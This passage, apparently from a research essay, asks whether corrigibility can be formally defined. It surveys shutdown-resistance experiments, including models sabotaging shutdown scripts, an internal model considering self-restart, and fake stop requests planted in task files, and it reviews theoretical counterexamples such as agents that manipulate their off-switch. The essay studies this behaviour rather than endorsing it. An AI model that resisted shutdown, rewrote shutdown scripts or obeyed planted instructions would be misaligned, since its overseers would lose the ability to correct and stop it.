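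Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), of Palisade Research, tested thirteen models on a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When Grok 4 was also told that this instruction took priority over all others, it still resisted 2% of the time.

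Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda had investigated an earlier version of this experiment in 2025, in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* They used a stricter measure, under which a model complied only if its very next action was the command that would shut it down. Even reading a file first counted as a failure. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition:

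| What the model was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the warning | 7% |
| In advance, to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| That allowing shutdown takes priority over the maths, and how to do it | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down after finishing the maths | 100% |

The clarified instructions also produced full compliance in o3 and o4-mini. Gemini's written reasoning suggested it was trying to finish the task, and often raised the possibility that getting past the shutdown was the real puzzle. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than a drive to survive. They didn't claim their wording would work everywhere, and Palisade's own clarified prompts worked less well in their tests.

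In the comments, a reader objected that theorists had predicted exactly this reasoning, in which a model with a task sees that shutdown would interrupt it and acts to prevent that. The reader added that an instruction about shutdown doesn't prevent other harmful actions that would help with the task. One of the researchers answered that if a model's goal comes from its prompt, the prompt can also limit how the model pursues it. They said they would worry much more about a goal that persisted across conversations.

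The experiment counts against the idea that models value survival for its own sake, but Soares and colleagues never assumed that. Their agent avoids shutdown only because shutdown would stop it from doing something else. Their account doesn't fit how easily one sentence in the prompt removed the behaviour. The clarified prompt ranks shutdown above the task, much as Nayebi's weights do, and the models mostly complied. They might comply less often if the competing goal came from training. Another commenter proposed testing this, and one of the researchers expected a trained goal to produce stronger resistance.

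### The tests of late 2026

More recent models show a similar sensitivity to wording. Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that, in tests by the Chinese group Fangcun AI, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash disabled shutdown software 39% of the time after a bare warning and 2% of the time after an explicit instruction to allow shutdown. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that a related model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases, and in 12% with extra safeguards. Concordia AI urges caution about this result because the model often recognized that it was being tested.

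*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) comes closer to answering Thorstad, because every agent in its main experiment had received a request to stop. The researchers inserted requests into recordings of half-finished computing tasks and let the models check a digital signature to confirm that a request was genuine. Across seven models, non-compliance averaged between 0.8% and 3.6%, depending on the source of the tasks. Some models confirmed the signature and still carried on, often explaining that the task came first. In one case, Kimi K3 was asked to stop because its budget was nearly spent, and it decided to "quickly apply the fix" while it still could.

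Biyani and colleagues also ran tests without the signature check and planted fake requests in files the agents read as part of their work. The table gives results for one set of command-line tasks.

| Model | Ignored a real request, check available | Ignored a real request, no check | Obeyed a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
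| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |

Without the check, the models that obeyed real requests most reliably also tended to obey fake ones. The 2015 model did not have this problem because its agent could always detect whether somebody had pressed the button. For a trained model that receives everything as text, much of the difficulty is in determining what counts as a press.

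Together, these results favour Thorstad on one point, since current models usually stop when someone they can identify clearly asks them to. They give less support to his wider claim, because the tasks were harmless and so the experiments don't show what a model would do if its actions were about to cause a catastrophe.

### Learning a concept without a formula

If models can learn about theft from examples, they might also learn to accept correction, even if nobody can write down exactly what that involves. When Harms proposed the formula in 2024 that turned out to reward ruin, Harms also thought that corrigibility is a single intuitive property that people can easily learn to imitate, and that training on examples might be more robust than trusting the formula. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposed training large general-purpose models whose overriding objective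 is to empower chosen people to guide, correct and control them.

The formula's failure doesn't refute this proposal, but there is hardly any evidence for it either. According to the summary of Wiblin's interview with Harms, recorded in October 2025, nobody had built a benchmark, trained a model or published a paper to test the idea in practice.

Examples may also fail to settle the cases that matter most. Suppose an AI could show its user a series of images that changed what the user wanted. Under one concept of corrigibility, this is manipulation the AI should avoid, while under another, the user has changed their mind and the AI should obey the new wishes. A reader of Harms's proposal pointed out that both concepts lead to the same behaviour until the AI can influence users this way. Examples of a weaker system behaving well therefore can't show which concept it has learned. Harms agreed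 that this was the murkiest part of the proposal.

By late 2025, Harms had also become more pessimistic about correcting a learned concept by trial and error. When an engine makes a grinding noise, a mechanic can adjust it until the noise stops, then drive the car to see whether the fault is gone. Developers can't safely test a very capable AI this way. A mechanic who understands engines also knows to check the exhaust, but developers have no comparable theory of minds, so their adjustments may only make the AI look safer.

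### What a definition adds to a test

Researchers who test trained models still have to decide what counts as resisting shutdown, and their criteria differ. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted any delay, while Palisade counted only successful sabotage. Under the grading instructions in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), pleading, bargaining and seeking a backup or transfer count as resistance. *SurvAIval* (2026) distinguishes open objections, delay, covert behaviour and direct intervention. It separately records how far the agent goes, since an agent can object and still carry out the shutdown.

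OpenAI disclosed a case that shows why the choice matters. According to IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), an internal model read in a chat that a system update would shut down its instance. It considered setting up an external job to restart itself, but dropped the idea. It saved handover notes, warned a researcher about the interruption, asked for a missing access key and moved itself to the new environment. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that this was not misalignment, but that a model which prepares for shutdown could make other incidents more serious. A rule that counts seeking a transfer as resistance would probably cover this behaviour, but one that counts only sabotage would not, and observing the model further can't settle which rule to use.

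Biyani and colleagues define each test by its task, a recording of that task, the agent, the shutdown request and when the request arrives, so anyone can see what their 63,000 tests covered and what they missed. Because the request always arrives, the tests can't detect an agent that would have prevented someone from making it. The five conditions from 2015 suggest further tests, such as whether programs that an agent has started keep running after the agent stops.

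Cullen and colleagues have already used a formal definition in this way. Because Neutrality rules out giving something up to influence shutdown, they tested whether models would do so. Models that had learned to vary their choices between shutdown times still often did. Without that test, the varied choices might have looked like success. The researchers found the failure before anyone had relied on the training to control a real system.

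## What evidence would tell the two readings apart, and what does the record show?

Arguments from the record usually begin with the number of definitions that have failed. Ten criterion-satisfying failures in the alignment literature are clear enough to count:

- An indifferent agent leaves stop functions out of its machines.
- An indifferent agent builds an arm that presses its button after a coin lands tails.
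- Holtman's agent lobbies people to delay new instructions.
- A low-impact agent takes sushi away from a customer.
- A low-impact agent saves a vase, collects its reward and lets the vase break.
- A low-impact agent builds a helper that it can't command.
- A robot with a sign error in its code sees no reason to obey its off switch.
- A robot that has learned all it can from people stops deferring to them.
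- A neutral agent builds the same arm as the indifferent one.
- An agent that maximizes Harms's measure of human power burns down the house.

Suppose, as before, that an early attempt fails 90% of the time even when a good definition exists. Ten failures in a row then have a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If no good definition exists, ten failures are certain, so they favour the resistance reading by about 2.9 to 1 (1/0.35). Someone who started with even odds should now give that reading a probability of about 74%. If the failure rate for early attempts were 70%, the ratio would be about 35 to 1 and the probability about 97%.

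This treats the ten failures as independent, which they aren't. Grouped by cause, they amount to about three. The runaway machinery, the lobbying and the burning house all come from a term that adds or subtracts the value of an imagined alternative. In the cases with the arm, the sushi, the vase and the helper, the criterion includes a comparison, and the agent gains by arranging the world to suit that comparison. The sign error and the robot that has finished learning are dangerous because the criterion relies on the agent's own beliefs about what people want.

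| How often early definitions fail when a good one exists | Ten independent failures | Ten failures that amount to three |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.9 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 70% | 35 to 1 | 2.9 to 1 |

Nobody has measured how often early definitions fail. Rogaway expects first attempts at complicated definitions to contain mistakes, but says that in a good definition these don't greatly reduce the contribution's value. Presumably, then, fewer early definitions fail outright than contain mistakes.

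One could estimate the failure rate from a single well-documented history, the six attempts to define a random sequence between 1919 and 1966. Four failed: von Mises's original, the version that Popper and others proposed, Wald's lists of rules, and Martin-Löf's first idea about complexity. Wald's later improvisation and Martin-Löf's 1966 definition succeeded. The observed failure rate is 67%, but a sample of six is compatible with rates from roughly 30% to 90%. Over that range, the ratio for ten independent failures runs from 2.9 to about 170,000.

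Some notions are also harder to define than others. Suppose half of definable notions have a failure rate of 70% and the other half a rate of 97%. Ten failures in a row then have a probability of about 38%, nearly all of it from the harder half, and the ratio falls to 2.6. A long run of failures may mean only that alignment is hard to define but still definable. The count favours the resistance reading, but the strength of that evidence can range from weak to overwhelming under different plausible inputs.

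### Progressive and degenerating programmes

Scientists can't judge a theory by counting its failures either, because every important theory conflicts with some observations. In the nineteenth century, Uranus and Mercury both strayed from the paths that Newton's theory predicted, and at first the two failures looked much alike. Astronomers suspected that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They also looked for a planet near Mercury but found nothing. Mercury's discrepancy remained until Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity.

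The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed judging whole series of theories, which he called research programmes. The theories in a programme share a few central claims, which scientists protect by changing other assumptions when a prediction fails. In *Science and Pseudoscience*, a 1973 lecture, Lakatos called a programme progressive if it leads to the discovery of unexpected facts. Edmond Halley, for example, used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet decades in advance. In a degenerating programme, new versions only accommodate known facts. Lakatos's example was Marxism, whose defenders explained after the event why the first socialist revolution had happened in industrially backward Russia.

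The search for alignment definitions has a similar structure. The central claim is that some formal condition makes an agent safe to correct, and researchers blame each failure on the particular formula. That is reasonable as long as the next formula does more than avoid the last counterexample. People who hold the resistance reading can also protect their central claim, by dismissing any definition that works as too narrow to count as alignment. Neither claim is tested much unless its supporters say in advance what evidence would change their minds.

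Lakatos set no deadline for a programme to succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives the example of Copernicus's theory. If the Earth moves round the Sun, the nearest stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, but astronomers couldn't detect this until 1838, almost three centuries after Copernicus published. Lakatos also thought it honest to keep working on a degenerating programme, provided its record stays public. Alignment researchers have done well by that standard. Harms published the flaw in the power formula, and Cullen and colleagues announced the mistake that had inflated their first results.

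### Counterexamples to Euler's formula

Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963) deals more directly with definitions. It is an imaginary classroom discussion, based on real history, about a formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces:

vertices − edges + faces = 2

For a cube, the number of vertices minus edges plus faces is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher presents a proof by the mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy, which begins by removing one face and stretching the rest out flat, as if the surface were rubber. A pupil then describes a cube with a smaller, cube-shaped hollow inside it. This has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 12 faces, so the formula gives 4.

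One pupil wants to abandon the formula. Another, Delta, replies that the hollow cube isn't a polyhedron, because a polyhedron is a surface and the cube has two. The class then finds a single surface that gives 3, made of two triangular pyramids that share an edge. Delta changes the definition again, and the class answers with a picture frame, which gives 0, and a cylinder, which gives 1. Somebody sarcastically suggests defining a polyhedron as anything that satisfies the formula. The teacher calls Delta's method monster-barring, which can exclude any counterexample without explaining it.

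It is more useful to find which step of the proof fails for the counterexample. The proof removes one face and stretches the rest flat, which is impossible with a hollow cube or a picture frame. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, mathematicians can therefore restrict the theorem to "normal" polyhedra, without hollows or tunnels. This excludes too much, because a cube with a square hole drilled through it still gives 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. It is better to ask how the three numbers are related in every polyhedron. Mathematicians eventually found that each tunnel lowers the total by 2, provided that no face has a hole in it, so the picture frame became an ordinary example of a more general rule. *Lakatos as dialectical realist* (2009) lists turning counterexamples into new examples as the last step of Lakatos's method.

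*An Examination of Counterexamples* notes that the faulty step is sometimes hidden. This is common in alignment. For example, the coin and the mechanical arm refute the assumption that an agent indifferent to the probability of a button press has no reason to cause one. That assumption lies outside the 2015 indifference proof, and the two counterexamples don't refute any step of the proof itself.

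Holtman's repair changed the part of the formula that relied on this assumption. Thornley openly excluded subagents from his problem, much as mathematicians restricted Euler's formula to normal polyhedra. Nayebi defines subagents as obedient, which is closer to monster-barring.

### Six tests

If a good definition exists, each repaired version should exclude the latest unsafe design while still excluding the earlier ones. If alignment cannot be defined, most repairs should fix one failure but introduce another, and old counterexamples should keep returning. The two most useful tests are probably whether repairs keep earlier gains and whether old counterexamples stay solved, because these depend less than the others on how many people work on the subject.

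If researchers started from different ideas and arrived at equivalent definitions, that would be even stronger evidence, since it is unlikely to happen by accident. A lack of such results proves less, because researchers may have been defining different properties. Small differences of detail don't matter much here. Rogaway points out that cryptographers can change how many strings a distinguisher may request, or how they measure its success, and keep the central idea of telling real output from random output.

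Two further tests are whether anyone can make something useful that meets the definition, and whether other researchers build on the definition. Both take time and labour, so a small field would do badly on them whichever reading is right.

The remaining test is whether a definition predicts failures that nobody had noticed. Rogaway thinks the first person to define a complicated goal normally breaks all the existing protocols for it without much effort. The prediction has to specify which design will fail and how, since the resistance reading already implies that something will go wrong with every design.

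The table applies the six tests to the alignment proposals and to definitions of encryption as they stood in 1998. Those definitions were then 16 years old, as utility indifference is now. The other alignment proposals are younger, and the newest are about two years old.

| Test | Utility indifference | Impact measures | Off-switch games | Newer shutdown definitions | Encryption in 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
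| Do repairs keep earlier gains? | Partly. Holtman's version reduces the coin problem, but needs an extra penalty to make machines stoppable. | Often not. The stepwise baseline stops agents undoing their task but removes their reason to clean up. | Partly. Versions with human error include the original theorem as a special case but lose its guarantee. | Partly. Thornley's agents need no correction term, but he dropped the condition on subagents. | Yes. A scheme that withstands attackers who can request decryptions also meets the 1982 definition. |
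| Do old counterexamples stay solved? | Partly. At good odds, Holtman's agent still takes the gamble with the arm attached. | No. Two papers from 2025 brought back choices that had already failed in gridworlds, though one author has since changed his. | No. A robot with the wrong model can also defeat a trial period of obedience. | No. The arm defeats Neutrality, and a subtracted term ruined Harms's formula. | Yes. A rival can't double a hidden bid if the scheme meets the 1991 definition. |
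| Do independent definitions prove equivalent? | No. Armstrong and O'Rourke's methods produce agents that behave differently. | No. A helper undermines attainable utility preservation more than relative reachability. | No. Good's theorem on free information is similar but doesn't define deference. | No. Nayebi's agent asks before every action, while Thornley's need never ask. | Yes. Non-malleability matches the strongest form of chosen-ciphertext security. |
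| Do useful constructions exist? | Only in simulation. Holtman's agent runs a toy car factory. | Partly. An agent avoided many side effects in SafeLife, but not all. | Only in simulation. Benavoli and colleagues' robots sometimes defer in games about recipes. | Partly. Small agents learn to vary their run length, but language models still usually pay to influence shutdown. | Yes. Cramer and Shoup's scheme is efficient. |
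| Do others build on the definition? | Partly. Thornley and Nayebi start from the 2015 paper but abandon its correction term. | Yes. Nayebi uses an impact measure as one of his five goals. | Yes. At least five later groups have analysed variants. | Too early to tell. Much of the follow-up work involves the original authors. | Yes. Several groups extended the 1982 definition to stronger attackers. |
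| Does it predict new failures? | Yes. A gap in Holtman's proof led him to a sabotage device that exploits his design. | Yes. Armstrong worked out the helper from the formula before any agent had built one. | Yes. The theory shows when a robot will defer to a careless supervisor and bypass a careful one. | Yes. Neutrality suggested a test that trained language models then failed. | Yes. The 1991 definition covered the kind of attack that Bleichenbacher found in 1998. |

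Encryption passes every test, but other notions did much worse after the same length of time. In 1935, sixteen years after von Mises proposed his definition of randomness, three researchers had suggested similar repairs and none of them worked, which shows that researchers can agree and still be wrong. In 1979, sixteen years after Gettier's paper, philosophers were still finding counterexamples to each new definition of knowledge. Mathematicians later defined randomness successfully, but philosophers still have no agreed definition of knowledge, so poor results after sixteen years don't show whether a notion will eventually be defined.

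Alignment has no equivalent of Ville's betting strategies, which dealt with a whole class of flaws at once. A rule for deciding when another machine's actions count as the agent's own might do the same for Armstrong's helper, disobedient successors and runaway machinery. The lack of such a general fix is probably the best evidence in the table for the resistance reading.

The return of the mechanical arm is harder to interpret. Nobody seems to have added counterfactual reasoning to Neutrality. If adding it removes the agent's reason to build the arm, and the agent still won't give up anything to influence shutdown, the repair used for utility indifference will have worked here too. If adding it brings back a motive to influence shutdown, it would replace one problem with another, the kind of result the resistance reading predicts.

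Alignment researchers do best at predicting failures, although most of their predictions concern imaginary agents. The main exception is the test of Neutrality on language models.

There is little evidence that other researchers build on the newest definitions. In their work on shutdown tests, Biyani and colleagues cite the 2015 corrigibility paper, an analysis of the off-switch game and several of Thornley's papers, but Thornley is one of those colleagues.

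### What AI systems that prove theorems could add

Until recently, only people could work out the consequences of a new definition, and few had the time. That changed in 2026. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration in which 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, state that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, recounts how Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, on 20 November. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

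Harms's formula is a good example of what automated checking could do for alignment. In the house example, the person may want any of ten colours and may ask for any of ten, which makes 100 combinations. For each one, the AI can paint the house in one of the ten colours or burn it down. The formula scores each combination separately, so a program has to compare only 1,100 numbers:

| | Paint the house as asked | Burn it down |
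|---|---|---|
| The request differs from what the person wants (90 combinations) | 10 | −100 |
| The request matches what the person wants (10 combinations) | 10 − 10 = 0 | −100 + 1,000 = 900 |

In the second row, the formula subtracts the fire's loss once for each of the ten sets of values, which turns it into a gain of 1,000. The best policy is therefore to obey in 90 combinations and burn the house in the other ten. A short program could have found this policy in less than a second, while readers missed it for about a year. But the program would report it only as the best policy, and a person would still have to recognize that burning the house is a disaster.

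More capable AI systems could search for unsafe designs in much larger models, prove that two definitions are equivalent, or check whether an old counterexample defeats a new proposal. Published attempts to use AI this way on alignment definitions are hard to find. In March 2026, the forum question *What’s the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* asked whether anyone was using AI to search for insights in the theory of agents. Its author expected that someone had already thought of it.

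Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, explains that progress in proof may not help much because the main bottleneck is turning vague concerns into precise questions and choosing which ones matter. AI can suggest ways to formalize a concern, but Africa thinks it can't yet replace human judgement about whether a suggestion captures the right concern, and expected this to remain true for at least 18 months. Africa made this forecast in March, before the autumn's results, but those results concerned questions that people had already stated precisely.

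Mathematicians who write proofs for computers have a similar problem in making formal definitions match their intended meaning, a task they call "the alignment problem". *Aligning Information Theory and Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Claude has translated the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13.4 million lines of Lean. That is too much for anyone to read, but nobody needs to read the proof itself, because Lean checks it. However, Lean checks a statement only relative to its definitions, as *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026) explains, so a proof can pass every check and still be about the wrong thing.

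Researchers have ways to manage the risk that a formal definition doesn't mean what they intended. *Aligning Information Theory and Formal Verification* compared its definitions with the intended mathematics before letting AI complete the proofs. *Lean Atlas* (2026) describes a tool that starts from a theorem and picks out the definitions that can affect its meaning, leaving out anything used only in the proof, so a person has much less to check.

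This works well when people already know what a definition should mean. Somebody who translates a probability textbook into Lean can compare each definition with the book, but there is no such book for corrigibility. Lean would accept the 2015 indifference theorem because the theorem is true. A tool like this could direct the reader to the definition of indifference, but the reader would still have to think of the mechanical arm to see what was wrong with that definition.

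It is also hard to reward an AI for finding good definitions. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician Bessis writes that the real innovation in one of his papers was its language, especially two definitions, more than its main theorem. The paper never appeared in a journal, but a 700-page book used its language. A computer can check a theorem at once, but the value of Bessis's definitions became clear as other people used them. If developers rewarded an AI for safety definitions that it could prove a system meets, the AI would have a reason to propose weak ones, such as a definition of low impact that ignores what the system's helpers do.

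*Can we safely automate alignment research* is fairly optimistic about automating alignment research that resembles ordinary science, where people have a decent record of judging results. Their record in philosophy is worse. Deciding whether a formula captures what people want from a shutdown button seems to need both scientific and philosophical judgement.

The Riemann proof makes Snider hopeful that an AI that can work through 175,000 Lean files might also be able to research how neural networks work internally, apparently unsupervised for weeks. A reader replied that this is good news only if there is something for such research to find. The reader suspected that a superhuman alignment researcher would report that alignment, in the sense people need, "isn't even a thing", but admitted that this was only an intuition. Faster research makes finding a definition more likely only if one exists,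 so the proof can't help decide between the two readings until researchers apply such systems to alignment.

If they do, a long series of failures could be much stronger evidence. With a 90% failure rate, 100 independent failures would favour the resistance reading by about 38,000 to 1. But copies of one model would probably share many ideas, so their hundred attempts might count for little more than the ten human failures.

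An impossibility theorem would be more informative because it also covers designs that nobody has tried. Barak and colleagues proved such a theorem for obfuscation. AI systems seem well suited to looking for similar results about agents, since researchers can already state conditions such as Thornley's precisely. Such a result would show that certain conditions conflict, and people would then have to decide whether safety requires all of them.
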